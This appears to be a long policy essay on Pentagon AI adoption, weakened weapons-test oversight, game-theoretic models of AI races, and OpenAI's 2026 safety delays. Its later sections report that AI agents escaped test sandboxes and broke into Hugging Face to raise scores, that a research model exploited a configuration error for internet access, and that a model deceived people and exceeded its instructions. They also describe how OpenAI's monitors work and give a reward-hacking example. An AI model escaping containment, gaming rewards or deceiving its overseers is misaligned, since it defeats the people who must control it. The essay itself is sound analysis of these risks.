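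The Pentagon had built most of this capability under the old rules. Maven dated from 2017. In November 2024, six months before Hegseth cut the test office, Anthropic and Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, announced that they would offer Claude on classified networks. Only one frontier developer had authorisation for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks until 1 May 2026, when the Pentagon expanded the list to eight. The wider choice of suppliers may speed up later projects, but it came after the main campaign had ended.

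The effect of AI is also hard to separate from that of the aircraft, missiles and planners available in 2026. In CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan recommend "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do the same task with and without AI. Such a study could estimate how much time Maven saves and whether it makes analysts more or less accurate, neither of which can be measured by the daily number of targets.

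That number also doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets. US doctrine requires them to positively identify a target, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain a legal review before a commander approves a strike. If each target took one person 20 minutes to review, 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or 14 people working at all times for 24 hours. For 5,000 targets, it would take about 70 people. A large headquarters could manage that, but it could also reach the same totals by rushing the reviews.

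### What did not arrive

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the pace-setting projects had missed the July deadline for their first demonstrations and that the Pentagon had said nothing about their status. This is the most direct evidence that removing barriers is not enough, since these projects had the most support from senior officials. But it comes from one article, and one of its two authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which wants stronger controls on AI. The strategy required progress reports to senior officials, not to the public, and some of the work is secret. GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, was already in wide use.

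Later reporting is also mixed. In November, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) found that some early results in the armed services had fallen short of the hype.

Congress had also authorised a shared environment for testing AI, a team from across the Pentagon to evaluate models, and a committee to settle who is accountable for oversight. By August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. A shared testing environment could have saved time on every later model, so failing to invest in safety may itself slow fielding in this case.

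Suitable tests are scarce too. Jensen and Atalan searched a large collection of research papers and found 8,208 studies from 2025 on standard tests (benchmarks) for language models. Only about 2 percent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats. Their keyword search could have missed relevant work and would not have found classified tests, but the Pentagon's own guidelines also lack a ready supply of tests based on military tasks.

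The waiver board can do little about several other delays that Kane and Chaudhry describe. A new engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance. Accrediting the Pentagon's own computing facilities takes six to 18 months, and can take more than two years if they are classified or complex. A waiver could shorten some of the accreditation, but it can't supply engineers, computers or the rights to data. Contracts often leave those rights with the supplier, even when military operations produced the data.

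### Less oversight of weapons

GAO's June 2026 review is the best account so far of the cuts' effects. The test office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The cuts can't account for the whole drop. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee them.

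Even with a shorter list of programmes, the remaining staff each had more to do. Before the cuts, the office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post. Afterwards it had nearly six, and the partial recovery to 45 posts brought that down to just under four. These averages are a rough measure of workload because not every post involves assessing weapons.

The recovery was also uneven, as GAO's staffing table shows.

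| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Cyber testing nearly regained its old size, which may help with AI, while land warfare kept about a quarter of its posts. Staff told GAO that they were covering fields they did not know well, and the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That gap could matter for AI drones, since the Switchblade coped badly with jamming in Ukraine.

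Oversight was thinnest for programmes on the Pentagon's five-year fast track, known as the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 of them, though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more. Test staff worried that the armed services might choose the fast track partly to avoid tests that the law requires for other programmes.

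GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults but, as Scanlon notes, it identified no case where this had happened. The warning relied partly on interviews with test staff, who had just lost most of their colleagues and had reason to stress the damage. A year is also too short to judge the effects of the cuts. Most of the faults that a test in 2025 would have found are in weapons that troops will not use for several years. Any time saved on large programmes would hardly show yet for the same reason.

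Outsiders will find it harder to measure the effects. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the protests from members of Congress that followed. The test office's reports are the main public source on Fire Scout's faults. If the Pentagon stops publishing them, people will still see that a weapon arrived early but may not learn how well it works.

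### Less oversight of AI

The office most directly concerned with safe AI, the Responsible AI Division, had shrunk too. It is supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through careful testing, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Sullivan put forward the same theory in 2024. Yet only three of the division's ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Kane and Chaudhry report that the division began work on clearer test processes in the spring, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order.

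In 2022 the Pentagon set itself 64 tasks for responsible AI. It aimed to complete 76 percent of them by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, but by April 2026 it had completed 35, or 55 percent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The number of finished tasks is a poor measure of safety, because writing a policy and testing a weapon each count as one task. The Pentagon had not developed a way to measure whether the work made its AI more trustworthy.

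GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project's outputs. The ten are a small share of the 378 projects the Pentagon had reported by February, and GAO did not choose them to represent the rest, but the answers suggest that some teams had few checks to remove.

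### Maven's accuracy and the Minab school strike

Maven's most recent public accuracy figures come from the 2024 evaluations, in which it scored 60 percent and human analysts scored 84 percent. The software may have improved in the two years since, and conditions in Iran differed from those in the evaluations, so its accuracy in the war is unknown.

The 40 percent error rate in the 2024 figures includes objects that Maven mislabelled but nobody would have attacked, and analysts can reject its suggestions. The rate therefore doesn't show how many strikes hit the wrong target. To estimate how many errors led to strikes, investigators would need to know how often people caught them and have the missing record of Maven's accuracy during the campaign.

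The strike on the school in Minab has become the most prominent example in arguments about military AI, but the evidence does not prove that AI failed. Kane and Chaudhry point to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, which make it less likely that software analyzed the school and misclassified it as a military building. A model could still have contributed to the strike by correctly processing a database entry that was years old. The evidence does not settle whether Maven or Claude helped to select or rank the target using the outdated information, or whether the pace of the campaign gave analysts too little time to notice the mistake.

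There is also no evidence that the test office, at its former size, would have prevented the strike. Its staff do not check individual targets. A realistic test of the whole targeting process might have revealed that old records were passing through unchecked, but only if testers had included such records. Commanders would then have had to act on the result to prevent the strike.

### The case for the cuts

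The Pentagon said the cuts to the test office were meant to ensure "that warfighters get what they need faster", according to DefenseScoop. Its argument has some support. The armed services have their own test teams, so a central office can duplicate their work. In December 2025, GAO criticised the Pentagon's testing policies as poorly suited to fast development, and it later found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who want more testing, think the removal of many self-imposed rules was long overdue.

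Officials in the AI office also welcomed the changes. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes said that moving the office under the research and engineering chief had sent "strong signals to the department" that applied AI was a priority. A clear order from senior leaders can end arguments between offices without removing any test, and such an order may have contributed more to GenAI.mil's rapid spread than any waiver.

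Hegseth acknowledged the danger of faster purchasing in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed or flawed programmes so that troops do not go into battle with outdated equipment. This makes sense when a flawed programme only wastes money, but a flaw that reaches the battlefield is also an operational risk.

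The claim that the test office's work was redundant is harder to assess, because the Pentagon has not published the internal review behind it. By May 2026 it had given Congress neither a justification for the cuts nor a required analysis of their effects, according to a letter from two Democratic members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Both members oppose the cuts, but they cite GAO for this point. Within four months, the Pentagon restored 15 of the 96 civilian posts it had cut from the office's 126. It would have had little reason to do so if all 96 had been unnecessary, which counts against the claim.

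## How the speed cost of safety changes an AI race

The Pentagon can order a testing post restored, but a company racing to build the most capable AI model has less freedom to add safety checks, because its rivals may gain from every month it spends on them. How much this rivalry reduces safety work depends on the speed cost of safety, which is how much each unit of safety work slows a developer down. A developer that wants to win will do safety work unasked if it saves time, but if it slows development, each developer has a reason to do less of it, and a stronger reason once its rivals have cut theirs.

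Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of AI races. Most assume that investing in safety slows development, so they can't be used to test whether it does. They are more useful for working out how much a race would change if the slowdown were smaller.

### A race in which caution costs points

In the best-known model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between zero and some maximum. The team then picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety), and its score is

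*score = capability − safety*

The team with the highest score wins. The probability that its project ends in disaster is one minus its safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own choice. With a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

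| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams does too in most situations. The researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, so it can maintain very little safety when a rival is close behind.

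The percentages are not forecasts. Each team chooses only once, and the model has no regulator, no customers and no partial accidents.

### Changing the speed cost

In this model, each unit of safety costs a team one point. As an illustration that is not part of the published model, suppose that it costs *k* points instead, where *k* is the speed cost of safety:

*score = capability − k × safety*

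If a leader is 0.3 ahead of a rival with a safety level of zero, its own safety level can be at most 0.3/*k* before it falls behind. The table shows that limit and the average probability of disaster across all the leads that could arise by chance, with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities.

| *k* | Most safety a leader 0.3 ahead can afford | Average chance of disaster, two teams | Average chance of disaster, five teams |
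|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 1 (full safety) | 27% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 22% |
| below 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

When *k* is negative, safety adds to a team's score and helps it win, so every team chooses full safety. When *k* is small but positive, some danger remains because many races are close. The lead is smaller than 0.1 in about a fifth of races between two teams and about two-fifths of races among five. In those races, the leader can't choose full safety without risking its lead, even when *k* is only 0.1.

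Delays measured in weapons programmes can't be converted into a value of *k*, because the model's points don't correspond to months. But the direction of the effect agrees with the original paper, in which Armstrong and colleagues found less danger when skimping on precautions brings only a small advantage. They thought the technology largely determined the size of that advantage, and suggested steering research towards approaches that reward risk-taking less. The X-62A test aircraft's protective system made each new AI pilot quicker to test, which suggests that developers and governments have some control too.

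A newer two-country model, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), explicitly includes the speed gained by cutting safety. A country that races accepts a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1, and gains a boost equal to the safety it gave up divided by the uncertainty of the technology. If two countries are equally capable and only one races, that country wins 73 percent of the time when the uncertainty is 0.15, but only 56 percent when it is 0.6. Cutting safety therefore helps less when luck has more influence on who wins. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium.

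### Safety that does not pay the developer

A low speed cost would not be enough to ensure adequate investment in safety, because a developer bears the whole speed cost of preventing a harm but receives only part of the benefit. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an analysis of competition between AI companies, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that the harm from a product often falls on people who never bought it. A biased program for assessing defendants, for example, harms the defendants more than the courts that buy it. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst disasters.

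Drug makers, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. AI companies face weaker pressure of this kind, partly because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms also have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

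Safety work can save time and still be passed over for work that saves more. Suppose a month of engineers' time spent on testing prevents six weeks of delay, while the same month spent on better training methods saves ten weeks. A racing developer with too few engineers to do both would choose the training methods. Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that their argument requires only that safety adds less speed than other available investments.

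The time savings may also come too late. In the earlier example of reusable test tools, the team's sixth release arrived a year later than it would have without them. If that release decided the race, the team would lose even though the tools would save time in the long run.

A developer may also do only the safety work that helps it compete. Suppose, in another invented case, that the first 0.4 units of safety raise a team's score because they catch faults that would have stopped development, while every further unit lowers it by one point. A team with no lead would stop at 0.4 and face a 60 percent chance of disaster. A team 0.3 points ahead of that rival could go up to 0.7 before losing its lead. The average effect of all this safety work could be little or no slowdown, even though competition had removed the most important part.

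*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the best case that competition encourages safety investment. In its economic model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. Bad advice or offensive replies cost a firm money, so a firm that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The company that supplies the language model may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit.

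Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Competition is therefore most likely to support safety work on errors that cost the company money. It protects less against rare failures that mainly hurt outsiders or would cost more than the company could pay.

### How much of the problem is the prize?

Companies might race because they don't bear all the harm, or because they want to arrive first. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they would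 take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan then removes each motive in turn. The result depends on the order, but on average the contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap in risk. That share falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would therefore leave much of the problem in place, since each would still want to beat the others.

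More safety research alone would help less than slowing down together. If every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. A company that slows down on its own also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly follow.

These results come from a scenario rather than from measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. In the model, computing power spent on safety is also unavailable for other uses, which leaves out safety work that speeds up research.

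Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. If some safety work saved time, these results should be weaker, though the models don't show by how much.

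Being first is not always an advantage. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms sometimes release a product too early to gain a lead, but at other times they wait to learn from a rival's experience. A developer that expects to learn from others' mistakes has less reason to cut its own testing.

### When rivals can hold back together

Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off being careful but each expects to gain by cutting corners. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

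- Each company trusts the others to be careful.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- A company that is careful alone loses little.
- A company that cuts corners alone gains little.
- All of them lose a lot if nobody is careful.

Reducing the time that safety work takes directly improves the third and fourth conditions. Suppose each company gets 4 if both are careful and 1 if both are hasty. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the hasty company gets 3. A company should then be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. If safety work took less time, a careful company would lose less ground to a hasty rival. Raising its payoff from 0 to 0.75 would lower the threshold from 50 to 20 percent.

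Trust wouldn't be enough if haste against a careful rival were worth 5, because each company would then do better by cutting corners whatever the other did. Somebody would have to change the payoffs, for example by fining the hasty company. Such penalties seem to matter in other industries. Askell and colleagues report that the American nuclear industry's self-regulation is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can punish nuclear operators that break the rules.

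*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) argues that two profit-seeking firms can sometimes restrain themselves without a regulator. In its model, each firm can change its speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, they race, and when it is high, racing is not a stable outcome. In between, either racing or mutual restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

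Suppose two firms can each increase capability by one unit a year, safety knowledge grows by 0.6 units a year, and each unit of capability that both firms gain raises their profits by about 10 percent. If both limit capability growth to 0.6 units a year to match safety knowledge, each gives up about 4 percentage points of annual profit growth. Both are better off with this limit if racing carries an effective disaster risk above 4 percent a year, but each may still race if it expects the other to.

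Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, but Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. The firms get this progress for free, so the result gives strong reason to doubt that cheap safety research alone would end a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also treats the pace of safety learning as fixed. Neither model covers a developer whose safety work speeds up its development.

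Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close mainly gives them a reason to gamble. When firms can react to each other over time, seeing a rival's progress also lets them answer restraint with restraint. This repeated setting is closer to a contest in which companies release new models every few months.

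### When safer technology raises the total risk

Making a technology safer can encourage people to use more dangerous versions of it, an effect called risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines this effect in a race between two states. Each state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster harms both, and each state would rather lose the race than suffer one.

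In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is low and one state starts ahead of the other. If the most powerful version of the AI has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state deploys anything at first. If the state that is behind catches up, both use a weaker version. When the risk is below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful AI throughout the race. Under the settings chosen for the example, this would raise the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 percent to about 17 percent.

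Further improvements would then reduce the total risk, because both states would already be using the most powerful version. The harmful effect is also less likely when enmity is high, since hostile states are more willing to deploy a dangerous system. The finding is therefore a poor argument against making weapons safer in the middle of a war. It is more relevant to governments that have held back from fully autonomous weapons because they fear mistakes, since partial progress on safety could persuade them to field such weapons while substantial risks remain.

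Stafford and colleagues also find that close races are sometimes safer. When enmity is high, a state that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on technology it doesn't understand. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, capability never changes, so a team can't become safer by learning, and a small lead always means more danger.

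### How people behave in a race

An experiment gives some support to the idea that those who fall behind in a race take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move, worth one step, or an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps and a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or drew, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

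The researchers expected safer play when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponent's behaviour did. In the fullest analyses, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of the player making an unsafe move in the next round by roughly 80 to 90 percent.

Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect depended on the player's own previous move, and it was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for the player's first move. They had not planned these analyses in advance, so another experiment would need to confirm the result.

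The players bore the risk of their own unsafe moves, and many still chose them often. This suggests that making companies liable for harm may not be enough to stop them copying a reckless rival. But an unsafe move always gave the same speed advantage, so the experiment can't show whether people would stop making unsafe moves if the advantage were smaller. A version in which an unsafe move was worth 1.1 steps, or fewer steps than a safe move, would test that. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models play the same game in more extreme ways than people do, so they would be poor substitutes for human players.

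### Militaries racing for superiority

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, argued in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that winning a technology race does not make a country secure. Superior weapons may deter attacks but not accidents. New technology also spreads quickly, often to countries with lower safety standards and less money for safety. A lead might therefore give the United States a short advantage, followed by a long period of exposure to other countries' accidents as well as its own.

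Danzig expected people to be a weak safeguard. He told Breaking Defense in *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), "Error is as important as malevolence." Operators who get all their information from a machine can't check it independently, and a military can't fully test a system against tactics an enemy hasn't yet revealed. The article's examples include the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

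He advised building in safeguards during design, because adding them once a military depends on a system can be extremely expensive or even impossible. If he is right, skipping safety work saves time at first but makes that work more expensive later. A military that expected to use a system for decades would have reason to do the work early, but one that expected a war next year might not.

Danzig's argument weakens Hegseth's case for speed, because moving fast risks accidents that being ahead can't prevent. But Danzig accepted that the United States had strong reasons to seek superiority and admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risks. His argument therefore doesn't show that the United States would be safer if it slowed down alone, since rivals with lower standards would continue.

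Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race lowers safety standards. They think hurried adoption could weaken the United States against China by putting unreliable and easily attacked systems into its defences. They point out that engineers developed formal limits on acceptable risk for nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union. This shows that a country can keep firm safety standards during a military race. But such standards would probably be harder to keep in AI, because an armed force or an AI company might gain more from being first than the operator of a power station does.

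Danzig also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on reporting accidents, sharing controls and making joint contingency plans, as it had done with nuclear weapons. The model by Stafford and colleagues suggests some care about what to share, because a method that makes a powerful weapon slightly safer could lead a cautious rival to deploy it. A hotline or an accident report helps contain a disaster without making a weapon more attractive to use.

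## What frontier developers' releases and military contracts show

In race models, the delay caused by safety work is an assumption, but in 2026 OpenAI published figures that help to estimate it. Safety work slowed the company's research and held back at least one model, apparently by weeks. Some of the time was lost because earlier safeguards had proved too weak. Frontier developers' dealings with the Pentagon are weaker evidence about speed, because the best-known dispute was mainly about how the military may use a model.

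### OpenAI's delays in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to get a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

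A second concern followed within weeks, when OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model called Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for managing severe risks, requires safeguards during the development of such a model, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI therefore slowed its work on Astra.

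| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused some research computing after the Hugging Face break-in |
| 7 August | Slowed development of Astra |
| By 18 August | Paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 3 September | Began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
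| 28 September | Confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). The model did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend and stays within its authority. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it deceived people more than earlier models did and was more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

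Customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade if the release would otherwise have come in October and GPT-6.2 Astra took its place between 15 and 18 November. OpenAI might have released GPT-6.2 Astra in November anyway, in which case customers missed an intermediate version for a few weeks. The training pauses may also delay later models, and that delay would not show yet.

The Pentagon's test office would probably have attributed this delay to a fault found in testing. Without the tests, OpenAI could have released the model in October, but customers would have received a more deceptive model. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the fault justified the delay, because OpenAI set the standard and decided whether the model met it.

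The burden of monitoring is easier to measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitors need about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use they watch. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power.

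If computing power were the only limit on a 90-day project and OpenAI monitored all the computing, the project would take 108 days, a slowdown of 0.2 months per month of work. The monitoring would save time overall if it prevented more than 18 days of stoppages, or about one and a third pauses like the one in August. The real slowdown is probably smaller because some of the computing in a training run isn't monitored, and OpenAI reports that the overhead varies a great deal between types of work.

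OpenAI lost time that stronger safeguards might have saved. Raising security in its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August many Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to better protected systems. The company could have done much of this work before July, without interrupting experiments. But the break-in was only one reason for the tighter security. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and Astra's hacking abilities would have warranted stronger protection anyway.

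The September pause shows that better monitoring can also slow a developer down. Monitors detected that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped for 11 days to investigate and close the gap. A company with weaker monitoring might have missed the problem and kept working, and would have looked faster until something went wrong.

In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter demands for evidence slow releases but also give it more confidence to proceed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The statement is more believable because a company rarely gains customers by announcing that it is slow. But California had just sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, so the company had a strong reason to look careful.

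The delays did not obviously push OpenAI out of the group of leading developers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the model had taken "some extra time" to meet safety and alignment standards. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI still claimed at the release that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models.

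### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's slowdown did not lead Anthropic, its main rival, to slow down too. In mid-August Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but a company that falls behind while it slows down gets little protection from a rival's caution.

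OpenAI had prepared for this problem in the April 2025 version of its framework, which said "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

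Those conditions limit abuse but still allow a large reduction. Suppose OpenAI tests a dangerous model for eight weeks and a rival releases a similar one after two. OpenAI could cut its tests to three weeks and still be the more careful company. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower everyone's standards. But a company may be more willing to promise stricter rules if it knows it won't have to keep them alone.

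OpenAI may change this wording. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it considered the original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own and had promised a revision, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI slowed Astra that month without waiting for its rivals to slow down, so the clause did not determine what happened in that case.

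Anthropic also made its commitments more dependent on competitors. In February 2026 it dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, a decision to delay depends partly on whether Anthropic believes it is ahead.

Some OpenAI staff wanted companies to slow down together. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, accepted that the turn towards safety would have drawbacks but thought keeping public confidence justified them, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports.

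On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models reached an agreed level of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open where the first threshold should lie and how a company would pass. OpenAI said its own pauses had hurt its competitive position and argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind.

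This is indirect evidence that OpenAI expects safety work to slow it down overall. If the work saved time, the company would gain by doing it while its rivals did not, and would have little commercial reason to want them bound by the same rules. But it may also want shared standards because they could burden smaller rivals more than OpenAI, or because it fears an accident at another laboratory.

### When alignment limits military use

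Slower releases could still speed military adoption if better aligned models are easier to deploy. CNAS predicts that trust will replace capability as the main limit on military AI. It argues that alignment "may become the binding constraint" because restricting a system's access means giving up more as the system improves.

Greater capability does not by itself make it safe to lift those restrictions. Making a system more capable will usually reduce its errors if it is merely inaccurate, but if it has learned the wrong objective, it may pursue that objective more effectively. In an example from CNAS, people trained a robotic arm by watching it through a camera and rewarding it when it grasped an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, and a more capable arm would have been better at fooling its trainers.

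GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument well. It was more persistent than its predecessor, which should have made it more useful for long tasks, but OpenAI held it back because of how it behaved. GPT-6 Astra is a more mixed example. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI first offered it only to businesses, and the released version refuses to write working demonstrations of exploits. Those limits mainly guard against misuse by customers, and better alignment alone would not remove them.

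Military practice in 2026 fits the argument less well. A lack of trust did not prevent the use of Claude for targeting in Iran or the rapid spread of GenAI.mil. But people were supposed to check the output in both cases, and CNAS is mainly concerned with systems that work for long periods without supervision. The forecast will be better tested when a military has to decide whether to let an AI agent act on a command network by itself.

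It is also unclear who would do the alignment work the military needs. Developers have a commercial reason to make models reliable, but CNAS expects them to underinvest in alignment because they compete for market share through visible gains in capability. Commercial training may also transfer poorly to military use, because developers teach models to be honest and harmless, while a military may need a model that keeps secrets from some users and helps deceive an enemy without deceiving its own operators. CNAS therefore wants federal research agencies to fund the work companies neglect.

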